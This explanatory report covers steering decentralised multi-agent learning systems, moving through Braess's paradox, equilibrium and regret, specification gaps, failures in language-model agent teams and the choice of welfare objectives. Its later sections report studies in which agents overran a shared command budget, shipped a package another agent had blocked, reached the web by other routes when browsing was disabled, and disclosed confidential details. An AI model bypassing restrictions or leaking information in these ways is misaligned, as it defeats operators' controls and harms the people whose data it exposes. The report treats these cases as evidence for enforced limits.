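# Steering decentralised multi-agent learning systems toward global objectives

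## Many learners and one global objective

In a multi-agent learning system, several programs, called *learning agents*, act in a shared environment, and each changes its behaviour in response to the rewards it receives. The system is decentralised when each agent learns and chooses its actions for itself, with no controller choosing for all of them. Routers on a data network can work this way, as can self-driving cars on the same streets, pricing programs in one market, and language-model agents working on different parts of one job.

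Usually somebody outside the system, such as the operator of the data network or the city, cares about how the whole system performs. Researchers call this outsider the designer, mediator, principal or planner, depending on their field. The designer has a *global objective*, a function $G$ that scores the system's behaviour. Each agent learns to increase its own *local reward* rather than $G$. Steering means changing rewards, payments, information or rules so that the agents' own learning leads to a high $G$.

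Agents need steering because those that do well for themselves often don't do well together. This can happen even when no agent is malicious or incompetent, and with only four drivers and five roads.

### Four drivers and a shortcut

The example comes from *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020), and *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues) reuses it. Four drivers travel from S to E. One route goes through A. Its first road, S–A, is narrow and takes 10 minutes for every car on it, so two cars need 20 minutes each and four need 40. Its second road, A–E, is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two kinds of road in the opposite order, taking a fixed 45 minutes from S to B and then 10 minutes per car from B to E.

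With two drivers on each route, everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Nobody gains by switching routes, because a driver who switched would be the third car on the other narrow road and would take 75 minutes.

Now the city opens a free link from A to B that takes no time at all. A driver can use both narrow roads and skip both wide ones. Suppose the drivers reconsider one at a time:

| Via A | Via B | Shortcut | Minutes via A / via B / shortcut | Total minutes |
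|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 65 / 65 / – | 260 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 65 / 75 / 50 | 265 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 75 / 75 / 60 | 270 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | – / 85 / 70 | 295 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | – / – / 80 | 320 |

The first driver to switch saves 15 minutes but adds 10 minutes to the trip of each of the two drivers on the B route. Each later driver who switches also shortens their own trip, and every switch raises the total travel time. In the end, all four drivers take 80 minutes each, 15 minutes more than before the city built anything.

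No driver gains by going back. A driver who returns to the A route still shares the narrow road S–A with the other three (40 minutes) and then takes the wide road (45 minutes), which makes 85 minutes in total. The B route also takes 85. The order in which the drivers switched made no difference. With four cars, a narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes and a wide one always takes 45, so the shortcut is the quickest choice whatever the others do. The old 65-minute arrangement is still possible, but no driver can restore it alone. A driver who leaves the shortcut loses 5 minutes and saves each of the other three 10.

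Dietrich Braess described the effect, known as Braess's paradox, in 1968. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) notes that researchers have observed it in New York, Boston and Seoul.

### Equilibrium, welfare and regret

The drivers are the agents. Write $a_i$ for the route that driver $i$ takes, $a_{-i}$ for everyone else's routes, and $c_i$ for driver $i$'s minutes. The local reward is $-c_i$. A set of choices is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent gains by changing its own choice alone:

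$$c_i(a_i, a_{-i}) \le c_i(a_i', a_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every alternative } a_i'.$$

Four cars on the shortcut satisfy this condition. Two on each of the old routes satisfied it until the link opened.

*Welfare* is the sum of the agents' payoffs, here $W(a) = -\sum_i c_i(a)$, which rises from −320 to −260 if the drivers get back to the even split. The designer's $G$ may simply be welfare, but it need not be; Kwon and colleagues also tried equal journey times and lower emissions on this same network. When $G$ is welfare, the standard measure of what self-interest costs is the *price of anarchy*, the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost the system could reach:

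$$\text{price of anarchy} = \frac{\max_{a \in \text{Nash}} \sum_i c_i(a)}{\min_a \sum_i c_i(a)} = \frac{320}{260} \approx 1.23.$$

Before the link opened, the ratio was 1. It is easy to check by hand for four drivers with three routes, but in general its numerator and denominator are both hard to compute, and Gemp and colleagues call the exact calculation intractable.

*Regret* measures how much an agent could have saved in a round by choosing differently while the others stayed put:

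$$\text{regret}_i = c_i(a_i, a_{-i}) - \min_{a_i'} c_i(a_i', a_{-i}).$$

With the link open and the drivers still split evenly, which is the best arrangement for the group, each driver has a regret of 15 minutes, since the shortcut would have taken 50 minutes instead of 65. With all four on the shortcut, which is the worst equilibrium, each has a regret of zero. This matters because many learning algorithms carry a guarantee about regret. A *no-regret learner*'s average shortfall against the best fixed strategy in hindsight goes to zero over time. That guarantee makes such learners predictable enough to steer with payments, but it does not ensure high welfare.

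### Learning while the others learn

In the table, the drivers moved in turn. Agents that take turns choosing their best reply always reach an equilibrium in a network of this type, but learning agents don't take turns.

If all four drivers in the network without the shortcut take the A route, each trip takes 85 minutes. Each driver can work out that the empty B route would take 55 minutes. If they all act on this the next morning, the B route takes 85 minutes, and the morning after that they all switch back. Each driver reasons correctly from the previous day's traffic, but the traffic changes when they all switch.

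Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, ran a version of this over 40 rounds with 18 agents built on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. The equilibrium puts nine agents on each of two routes, and the average over all rounds was very close to that. But when the agents read a full transcript of earlier rounds, most of them chose the same route in a typical round, leaving only about 15% on the other. When they read a short summary instead, the emptier route held around 40%, much closer to an even split.

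The general difficulty is called non-stationarity, or the moving-target problem. De La Fuente, Noguer i Alonso and Casadellà (2024), in *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put it in terms of an agent's *policy* $\pi_i$, its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The best policy for agent $i$ is

$$\pi_i^* = \arg\max_{\pi_i} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_{1,t}, \dots, a_{n,t}) \,\Big|\, \pi_i, \pi_{-i}\Big],$$

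where $R_i$ is the agent's reward, $s_t$ the state of the environment at time $t$, and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. The other agents' policies, $\pi_{-i}$, sit inside the expectation. When they learn, the right answer for agent $i$ changes, and its old experience describes an environment that no longer exists. The usual proofs that a single learner will converge assume a fixed environment, so they lapse.

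Where the learners go instead can be surprising. Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025), in *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, simulated 100 agents on a Braess network for 100,000 rounds. Each agent kept an estimate $Q(a)$ of the value of each route and, after taking route $a$ and receiving reward $r$, updated it by

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,(r - Q(a)),$$

where the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how fast new experience displaces old. One choice in a hundred was random. The agents did not settle at the equilibrium, in which everyone takes the shortcut at a cost of 2. With suitable learning rates they cycled: travel costs fell suddenly towards the optimum of 1.5, then crept back up as agents returned to the shortcut, then fell again. The cause was stale information. An agent updated only its estimate for the route it had just taken, so its estimates for the other two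 dated from whenever it last tried them. When the simulation gave agents equally fast feedback on all three routes, the cycles disappeared and average travel time got worse.

The benefit happened to arise from the settings used, so a traffic planner might reasonably take little reassurance from it.

A designer who has computed the equilibria still doesn't know how the learners will be behaving at a given moment. Michailidis and colleagues therefore replace the numerator of the price of anarchy with the expected cost of the agents' behaviour at time $t$, and call the result the Price of Learning.

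### What the designer can change

How a designer might get the four drivers back to 65 minutes depends on what the designer controls.

Sometimes the designer chooses the agents' rewards. The operator of a data network, for example, owns its routers and can train them on any objective. *Collective Intelligence and Braess' Paradox* shows in simulation that adding capacity can lower the network's total throughput when each router follows the conventional rule of sending all its traffic down the path that is currently best for that traffic. If the four drivers were routers trained instead to minimise total travel time, a router that left the crowded shortcut would lengthen its own trip by 5 minutes but cut the total from 320 minutes to 295. It would therefore leave, and the bad equilibrium would disappear.

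Commuters, however, want to get to work, and no designer can make them want a low city-wide average instead. Kwon and colleagues raise this objection to giving every agent the global objective, and they study a designer whose agents already have their own incentives. Such a designer can only add to existing rewards. In *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) write agent $i$'s new objective as $u_i(a) + t_i(a)$, its original payoff plus a transfer that depends on what everyone does. A toll is a negative transfer. On the four-driver network, any toll on the shortcut that drivers value at more than 15 minutes makes the even split the only equilibrium, and once they reach it nobody pays the toll. The designer needs to know how drivers trade money against time, and may also face a budget constraint. Hao and colleagues list the common requirement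 that expected transfers sum to zero, so that the scheme needs no outside subsidy.

A designer who cannot control rewards may still control the rules or the information. Closing the link between A and B changes the rules and restores the 65-minute commute at once. New York's mayor closed Broadway near Times Square in 2009 to relieve congestion, and Westminster City Council gave better traffic flow as one reason for closing the Strand in London to motorists. Choosing which road to close is difficult because it is hard to tell in advance whether a given network has the paradox.

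Changing the information agents receive can greatly change their behaviour, even when rewards and roads stay the same. In a second experiment, Goodyear and colleagues gave their 18 agents a shortcut. If all 18 take it, each pays 360, against 300 in the network without it. The average number on the shortcut ranged from 4.74 to 17.71, depending only on how the experimenters presented the history of play. The low figure came from agents that read a full transcript with their payoffs and everyone's route choices, and the high one from agents that read a summary of their own choices and regrets. Human subjects in an earlier laboratory experiment averaged 14.82. The summary made each agent better at picking its own route, but it brought the group almost exactly to the equilibrium that is worse for all of them. The experimenters were studying how to prompt game-playing agents, not how to reduce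 congestion, and the full transcripts also produced erratic play. The result is strong evidence that information can influence the group's behaviour, but it does not yet provide a method for steering it.

### Why nobody takes the wheel

A central controller could solve the problem by assigning two drivers to each route, but a decentralised system has no such controller. The definition used by De La Fuente and colleagues also excludes any central authority or shared memory that supplies global information or coordinates the agents' learning. This is stricter than a popular arrangement in which agents train together with shared information and then act alone. The definition still allows a designer to set a toll or close a road.

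One reason to do without a controller is scale. If agent $i$ has $|A_i|$ possible actions, the number of joint actions is $\prod_i |A_i|$. Four drivers with three routes have 81 joint actions, and 18 drivers have about 387 million. The drivers in the traffic example are interchangeable, so a planner only needs to consider how many take each route, which leaves 15 cases for four drivers. This simplification doesn't work for agents with different abilities and aims. Gemp and colleagues add that a coordinator has to collect all the agents' preferences, update them whenever they change, and never break down, because the whole system fails with it. Populations of agents are already large. Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post and humans only watch, drew around 200,000 verified agents in early 2026, according to Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams*.

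Communication is another obstacle, and more talk between agents does not necessarily remove it. In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance dropped when two language models, each holding private information, had to coordinate on 32 tasks that one model can solve alone. Across 11 models, the loss shrank as capability grew. The pairs went wrong more in conversation than in reasoning. They made unsupported claims, failed to question each other, did not combine what they knew, and accepted answers without working them out again. The same faults could affect a controller that depends on reports from such agents.

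The cars, routers or pricing programs may also belong to different people, none of whom answers to the designer. These owners can then compete even in how they set their learning algorithms. Carissimo and colleagues tested this in simulations of their Braess network. Travel times were lowest when all 100 agents used a learning rate of about 0.6, but an owner whose rivals all used 0.6 did best by choosing about 0.01. They found no single learning rate that every owner would keep if all the others used it too.

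## Why the agents' interactions cannot be specified in full

A designer without a central controller could still write a rulebook that tells each agent what to do in every situation. If the drivers in the Braess example had one, the city would not need tolls or redesigned rewards. Such a rulebook is easy to write for four drivers and three routes. It gets much harder with more agents, because the designer's goal concerns what the agents do together, while the instructions go to each agent separately.

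### From one specification to many

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, trace where the goal gets lost on the way to the agents. The designer begins with a global specification $\mathcal{F}^*$, a test that the behaviour of the whole system either passes or fails. (A global objective $G$ gives a score instead, but the argument is the same.) Since the agents act separately, the designer replaces $\mathcal{F}^*$ with one local specification for each of the $N$ agents. In practice this means deciding what each agent can observe, which actions it has and what earns it a reward. Each agent then learns a policy $\pi_i$ that should satisfy its own specification $\hat{\mathcal{F}}_i$. What the designer has actually asked for is

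$$\hat{\mathcal{F}} = \hat{\mathcal{F}}_1 \wedge \hat{\mathcal{F}}_2 \wedge \dots \wedge \hat{\mathcal{F}}_N,$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". Nothing guarantees that $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ is the same test as $\mathcal{F}^*$. Altmann and colleagues reserve the word *emergence* for behaviour that passes $\hat{\mathcal{F}}$ and fails $\mathcal{F}^*$.

They built a small example. Two agents start in neighbouring rooms of a grid world, equally far from the only door, and each has a target in the other's room. A step costs an agent 1 point and reaching the target earns it 50. The experimenters trained the agents separately, as if two vendors had supplied them, and each learned the shortest path. Together, they reached the door at the same moment and blocked each other until the program stopped the run after 30 steps. With $\otimes$ for running policies together,

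$$\mathcal{F}(\pi_1 \otimes \pi_2) \neq \mathcal{F}(\pi_1) \wedge \mathcal{F}(\pi_2).$$

The right-hand side is true, since each policy works alone. The left-hand side is false.

Splitting $\mathcal{F}^*$ into local specifications loses any requirement the goal places on combinations of the agents' choices. At the door, each agent can go or wait, and the designer accepts either outcome in which exactly one goes. But a local specification can restrict only one agent's choices, so if each agent is allowed both options, both may go at once. The designer can prevent this by requiring the left agent always to wait, but that also forbids the equally good outcome in which the left agent goes first, and it leaves the left agent stuck if the other one breaks down. A rule such as "give way to the agent on your right" works better, provided the agents can see each other and the designer foresaw the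 meeting.

More is lost when an agent is trained on its local specification, because the resulting policy usually meets that specification only most of the time or under certain conditions. In the two-room task, training converged for only 6 of 10 random seeds. This loss also occurs with single learners. Altmann and colleagues also assume that $\mathcal{F}^*$ is correct, though they concede that designers rarely have a perfect specification of what they want.

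Altmann and colleagues argue that interactions are often so complex that a designer can only simulate forward from the agents' actions to the outcome, and cannot work back from the desired joint behaviour to the right local rules. In the example of the four drivers, the designer can find the travel times for any set of routes with a little addition. Finding a rule that produces a chosen set of routes is harder. Suppose the designer wants two drivers on each of the old routes and one rule for everybody. No deterministic rule can do this if the drivers all have the same information, because they would all choose the same route. If each driver tosses a coin between the two routes, they split evenly with a probability of 6/16. To guarantee that split, the designer has to give different drivers different rules, and revise them when somebody stays at home.

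The agents may also lack the information they would need to follow a good rule. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, gives an exact condition for this. Let $\Omega(x)$ be what an agent observes when the true state of the world is $x$, and let $C(x)$ be the set of actions that are valid in that state. A deterministic rule that always picks a valid action exists if and only if

$$\bigcap_{x:\,\Omega(x)=y} C(x) \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every observation } y.$$

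An agent can be guaranteed to succeed only if all the states that look the same to it have at least one valid action in common. If $k$ states look the same and no two of them share a valid action, even the best randomised rule can guarantee success with a probability of only $1/k$. Heng tested this on a language model with 40 tasks in which three possible histories produced the same log. The model solved all 40 when the log included the deciding event. Without it, the model solved between 12 and 17, about what guessing would give. Longer reasoning, extra reviewers and majority votes brought no significant improvement.

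Altmann and colleagues got their agents through the door with two repairs. For agents that planned their routes, they made the cost of a step depend on its position, so that the two best paths differed in length, and the agents reached both targets in 16.8 steps on average. For the learning agents, they added an extra target that sent one agent on a short detour, which brought the total to 13 steps. They could design these repairs because they had watched the deadlock happen. In a second task, one agent kept trailing another that collected every coin first. The repairs carried over better there. Unwanted behaviour appeared in 15 of 20 random layouts, and the repairs saved at least four steps on average.

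The argument therefore gives a reason to expect that a designer will not get the local rules right before running the agents together, but it doesn't prove that good local rules are impossible. Two toy grid worlds are also weak evidence of how often designers get them wrong in practice. Altmann and colleagues make a simpler and possibly stronger point: if a designer could fully specify an agent's ideal behaviour, the specification could serve as the program, and the agent would have nothing left to learn.

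### Ten agents with five actions each

Checking every combination of actions, instead of deriving the right behaviour, quickly becomes infeasible. Ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ joint actions. A simulator that checked one per millisecond would finish in less than three hours, but would cover only a single moment. Two moments in a row allow $5^{20}$ combinations, about 95 trillion, which would take some 3,000 years to check at the same speed. There are even more combinations of rules for choosing actions. If each agent can distinguish just ten situations, it has $5^{10}$ possible rules, and the ten agents together have $5^{100}$, or roughly $8 \times 10^{69}$.

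Checking the agents two at a time takes much less work, since 45 pairs with 25 joint actions each make only 1,125 cases. But the system as a whole can still fail when every pair passes. In an example from Heng, three agents record the length of the same steel beam in different units. One conversion divides by 25 instead of 25.4, which looks plausible by itself, but after the full round of conversions a 1-metre beam is recorded as 1.016 metres. When Heng had agents with different partial views merge sets of terms, 9 of 40 merges contained conflicts that a pairwise check missed. A check of the whole network removed the conflicts from all nine.

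These numbers rule out a lookup table but not general rules, since "stop at a red light" covers an enormous number of situations in five words. The number of rules needed depends on how many situations need different treatment. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's *law of requisite variety* (1956) states that a controller needs at least as much variety, or number of possible states, as the thing it controls. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (Gershenson, 2014) gives the example of an industrial robot that installs four types of screw and therefore has to tell at least four situations apart. If the factory adds two types, the robot has to handle six. A rulebook for many agents likewise needs a separate response for every kind of joint situation that calls for one. The law doesn't require 9.8 million responses for our ten agents, because many of their joint actions may be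 equally harmless. But learning agents change their behaviour, so the designer cannot list in advance the situations that will need a response.

*Guiding the Self-organization of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gershenson, 2019) describes two ways to satisfy the law. The designer can increase the variety of the controller, which then becomes about as complicated as the system, or reduce the variety of the system with what Gershenson calls *mediators*, which arbitrate between the agents to reduce conflict. Traffic rules are an example, because once everybody drives on the same side, drivers no longer have to negotiate each encounter.

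### Traffic lights that coordinate themselves

*Guided self-organisation* builds on the use of mediators. Gershenson defines it as steering the self-organising dynamics of a system towards a desired configuration. The designer regulates how the parts can interact, and the overall pattern forms from those interactions.

Gershenson's example is a set of traffic lights. A central timetable for a whole city is hard to compute because the worst-case effort grows exponentially with the number of intersections. The number of waiting cars also changes with every cycle. In his scheme, each intersection has sensors and follows a few local rules. The street with more demand gets a green light sooner. Cars on quieter streets wait longer, so more of them gather behind the red light and leave as a group, or platoon. A platoon above a certain size can trigger a green light before it arrives and pass without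 stopping. The gaps between platoons leave room for crossing traffic. When the streets are crowded, the direction with more free space beyond the intersection gets preference, which prevents gridlock.

The designer only had to specify these rules for one intersection, and none of them refers to the city-wide pattern. Yet in simulations with up to ten thousand intersections, the lights coordinated efficiently and performed close to a theoretical optimum. Gershenson tested his own method, and he notes that the field has no standard benchmark for comparison. The lights adapt to traffic but do not learn, so they are easier to predict than the learning agents that are the main subject of this report.

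Passengers on the Mexico City Metro used to push onto trains before others could get off. In a trial in December 2016, researchers put up signs at Balderas station showing roughly where the doors would open and asking people to leave that space free. Passengers began to queue, sometimes up the stairs, although the signs had not asked them to and the researchers had not expected it. The authorities later extended the scheme to other busy stations.

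Self-organising systems can be harder to design and test than centralised ones, and Gershenson recommends central control where the problem has little variety. With his approach, the designer must also rely on simulation and trial, as was the case with the repairs to the two-room grid world.

### What goes wrong in teams of language models

Teams of language-model agents offer a practical test, because their designers write down roles and procedures in ordinary language. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 records of runs from seven software frameworks and sorted the failures into 14 types. Added up by category, the shares are as follows:

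| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is complete (12.4%), breaking the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Incorrect checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%) |

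The top row includes failures that poor specification did not cause. Only 13.3% of the failures in the table consist of agents breaking the requirements of their task or role, and some of those requirements were clear. For example, a user asked ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, for a word game without a fixed list of words, and ChatDev produced one with a fixed list. An earlier version of the study labelled the top row's category "specification issues" and put it at 41.77%, according to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The often-repeated figure of 79%, which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) quotes for "specification and coordination issues", matches the sum of the first two categories in that version.

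Better specification did help. When Cemri and colleagues improved the agents' role descriptions in ChatDev, its success rate rose by 9.4%. Adding a check of the finished program against the task's high-level objective raised it by 15.6%. They also compared ChatDev with MetaGPT, a similar system whose agents follow written operating procedures. MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer system design and misalignment failures, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. This is more encouraging than the interpretation in *ToMAS* (2026) that written roles and procedures reduce design failures but misalignment between agents persists. All the evidence comes from models of the GPT-4o generation, and a language model did most of the labelling, though it agreed well with human experts.

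The share also depends heavily on the system. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) reports that mistakes in dividing the task made up 34.48% of failures in one coding system and none in two others. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) attributes 11% of 1,440 failed checks on coding teams' work to cascades, in which one agent's broken part made another agent's correct work fail. It attributes 56% to missing features and incomplete logic.

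More detailed roles seem to do little for agents that debate a question. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) examined 3,211 failed debates between open-weight models, allowing more than one label per debate. The agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of the debates, and the way they reached agreement was faulty in 83.4%. Neither assigning explicit roles nor raising the number of agents from three to seven had a detectable effect on failures, but access to relevant documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. This fits Heng's result, since assigning roles cannot give agents facts they are missing.

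The problem persists in newer models. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in 488 scenarios with models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had its own private documents. The study identifies 20 types of failure but deliberately gives no rates. Agents with a directory of potential partners often contacted nobody unless the task description named who held the missing document. No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

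These studies show that detailed instructions often leave gaps between agents, and that agents do not reliably close those gaps themselves. None of them shows that a complete specification is impossible, and many of the failures, such as repeating a finished step, look preventable with better software.

### Where explicit rules work

The same research contains the best evidence for explicit protocols. Heng gave a team of three agents a shared limit of 20 command runs. Each agent had good reasons for the runs it used, but the team went over the limit in all five trials, using about three times as many runs as allowed. When the agents could see a running total, they still went over in four out of five. When the software around the agents kept the count and blocked the 21st run, the team stayed within the limit, and its average progress on the task did not fall. This evidence comes from one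 task with five trials per condition, and Heng works at a company, Tote AI. But the guarantee doesn't depend on the trials, because if every run has to pass through the counter, no behaviour by the agents, learned or otherwise, can take the total above 20.

Ashby's law explains why such a small rule is enough. The counter only needs the numbers from 0 to 20, because it doesn't have to distinguish between the many ways three agents might spend their budget.

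Shekkizhar and colleagues likewise found that agents' work was checked only where the protocol required it, for example when an automated comparison of two results failed a release. In their sealed-bid auctions, deceptive bidders gained nothing because the rules awarded the item to the highest authorised bid. Agents could ignore a rule that was only a message. In one run, a security agent marked a software package as malicious and wrote "BLOCK", but the release agent shipped it anyway.

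Explicit rules are also easier to inspect. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied if–then rules gathered from human specialists. Engineers could trace a conclusion step by step and edit the rule behind it, and within a narrow field such as the diagnosis of blood infections these systems could match human experts. Language-model agents are harder to inspect when they coordinate in ordinary language, which is ambiguous. But the expert systems failed on any question their rules did not cover, and extending the rules by hand was slow. Gershenson raises a similar objection to formal proofs of safety, which hold only for the closed, predefined situations they assume. The counter's guarantee is limited in the same way, since it fails if the agents find another way to run commands. Some of Shekkizhar and colleagues'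 agents got round similar restrictions, reaching the web by other routes when their browsing tools were off.

Explicit rules work best when the designer can state a limit in advance, a program can check it from the information it has, and the agents cannot bypass the program. Budgets, permissions and required approvals often meet these conditions.

A global objective is a poor substitute for such limits, because a score allows trade-offs. In the grid world, a target is worth 50 steps, so an agent will accept any detour shorter than that. An agent rewarded for a global score would likewise accept a breach of confidentiality if it raised the score enough. The score may also omit the breach. In one of Shekkizhar and colleagues' scenarios, a customer's agent and a supplier's agent settled a dispute for $24,000 and passed all ten checks on the outcome. But the supplier's agent had disclosed confidential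 details in the process, and it got only 4 out of 10 in a separate assessment of its conduct.

Rules do not specify which of the permitted outcomes is best. A limit of 20 runs, for example, does not specify what to use them for. In the contract negotiations that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, 175 agreements were valid, with both sides filing the same terms. In 73 of them, different terms would have left at least one side better off and neither side worse off.

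## Choosing the global objective

Rules can forbid some outcomes, but the designer still needs a global objective $G$ to rank the rest. In *Social choice ethics in artificial intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) explains that designers of AI systems meant to act on a society's combined views must decide whose views to include (standing), how to identify them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). Anyone who defines $G$ for many agents makes the same three decisions about payoffs, though they are easy to overlook when $G$ is a short formula.

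### What to measure, and for whom

In the traffic example, $G$ measured minutes of travel. It could also include emissions, which appear in no driver's reward. If $G$ is the sum of the agents' payoffs, those payoffs need a common unit. Suppose two agents get 9 and 1 under one arrangement, and 4 each under another. The first arrangement has the higher total, 10 against 8. But if the second agent's payoffs are recorded in a unit one-fifth the size, the payoffs become (9, 5) and (4, 20), and the second arrangement has the higher total, 24 against 14.

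Delay causes a similar problem. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) considers one AI agent acting for several principals who discount the future at different rates, and defines welfare as the sum of their discounted payoffs. A payoff of 10 that arrives after three rounds is worth 7.3 to a principal who discounts by 10% per round and 1.25 to one who discounts by 50%. The sum therefore puts little weight on impatient principals' preferences about the distant future.

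Leaving people out of the objective can matter even more. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems*, Yan, Ye and colleagues (2026) simulated a regulator who taxed and subsidised four competing firms to maximise a weighted sum of their profits. All four prices rose, by 8% to 30%, while each firm's profit after taxes and subsidies did not change. The regulator's objective improved substantially, but it did not include the customers, who paid more.

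### Total, minimum and inequality

Write $u_i$ for agent $i$'s payoff and $\bar u$ for the average. Three common ways to combine the payoffs are

$$W_{\text{total}} = \sum_i u_i, \qquad W_{\min} = \min_i u_i, \qquad W_{\text{ineq}} = \sum_i u_i - \lambda \sum_i |u_i - \bar u|,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for inequality. They rank the two arrangements as follows:

| Objective | (9, 1) | (4, 4) | Preferred |
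|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 10 | 8 | (9, 1) |
| Payoff of the worst-off agent | 1 | 4 | (4, 4) |
| Welfare minus inequality, λ = 1 | 2 | 8 | (4, 4) |
| Welfare minus inequality, λ = 0.1 | 9.2 | 8 | (9, 1) |

The third formula switches its preference at $\lambda = 1/4$. It can also penalise a change that helps one driver and delays nobody. Kwon and colleagues, who trained agents on an objective of this kind, gave total travel time and inequality equal weight. With those weights, if all four drivers take 65 minutes, the formula gives 260. If one driver then saves 4 minutes without delaying anybody, the total falls to 256 but the inequality term rises from 0 to 6, so the formula gives a worse value of 262.

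The generalised Gini function avoids this. As *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it, the designer sorts the payoffs from lowest to highest and computes

$$W_{\text{Gini}} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, u_{(k)}, \qquad w_1 \ge w_2 \ge \dots \ge w_n \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

Poorer agents get larger weights. No weight is negative, so a gain for one agent alone never lowers the score. Equal weights give the same ranking as total welfare, a special case that *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out. If all the weight is on $w_1$, the score is the worst-off agent's payoff. Of our two arrangements, (4, 4) scores higher when $w_1$ exceeds 5/8.

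Choosing any specific welfare function, including these formulas, requires a value judgement under the standard economic framework of Bergson and Samuelson, which *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) cites. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), this problem disappears only when there is a single agent or all agents receive the same payoff.

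The choice of objective matters more in some settings than in others. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that casts AI safety risks as two-player games, compared the total payoff, the worst-off player's payoff and Nash welfare, which is the product of the players' gains over their lowest payoffs. The three measures gave largely similar results, so the benchmark reports only the total. They could differ in Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way, because the total is often as high when one player gives way as when both cooperate.

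*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) found a bigger difference among trained agents in Clean Up, a simulated game in which apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river. Under the training method with the highest total return, agents harvested 1,405 apples and had a Nash welfare of 65. Under the method with the highest Nash welfare, they harvested 1,353 apples and scored 270. In another game, however, selecting for Nash welfare made some agents equal by reducing their harvest to that of ordinary selfish learners. The study therefore reports both measures, along with the lowest return of any agent.

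### What a wrong proxy costs

Instead of welfare, a designer may choose something easier to track, such as how often agents cooperate or how little it costs to make them. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, compared these proxies with welfare in a mathematical model. Its $N$ players meet in pairs. A cooperator pays $c$ to give the other player a larger benefit $b$, and a defector gives nothing. Players copy one another, and a player with payoff $f_X$ adopts the strategy of one with payoff $f_Y$ with probability

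$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (f_Y - f_X)}},$$

so a large $\beta$ means that they nearly always copy whoever does better. An institution spends $\theta$ on each cooperator, which raises that player's payoff by $a\theta$. If $a = 0.8$, a fifth of the money is lost on the way. With $i$ cooperators, the players' total payoff minus the institution's spending is

$$SW_i(\theta) = i\,\big[\,b - c - (1-a)\theta\,\big].$$

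Cooperation becomes more frequent as $\theta$ grows, but welfare does not keep rising if $a$ is below 1. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the best reward is then either zero or close to

$$\theta_\infty = \frac{1}{a}\Big(c + \frac{b}{N-1}\Big),$$

which just cancels the disadvantage of cooperating. The approximation improves as $\beta$ grows. With 100 players, $b = 2$, $c = 1$ and $a = 0.8$, this reward is about 1.28. A reward of 5 would make almost everyone cooperate, but the losses in paying it out would use up everything that cooperation produced. If $a$ is above 1, each unit spent creates more than a unit of payoff, and welfare tends to favour larger rewards than the cheapest one that meets a target for cooperation. A designer who maximises cooperation can therefore spend too much, and one who minimises cost can spend too little.

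Punishment does worse than reward because both the institution and the punished player lose. With 100 players and equally efficient incentives, the study's formula favours reward whenever each unit spent changes a player's payoff by at least 0.09. In the simulations, punishment was typically worth using only when the benefit of cooperation was exceptionally large compared with its cost, as in Nguyen and colleagues' example, where the ratio was 25.

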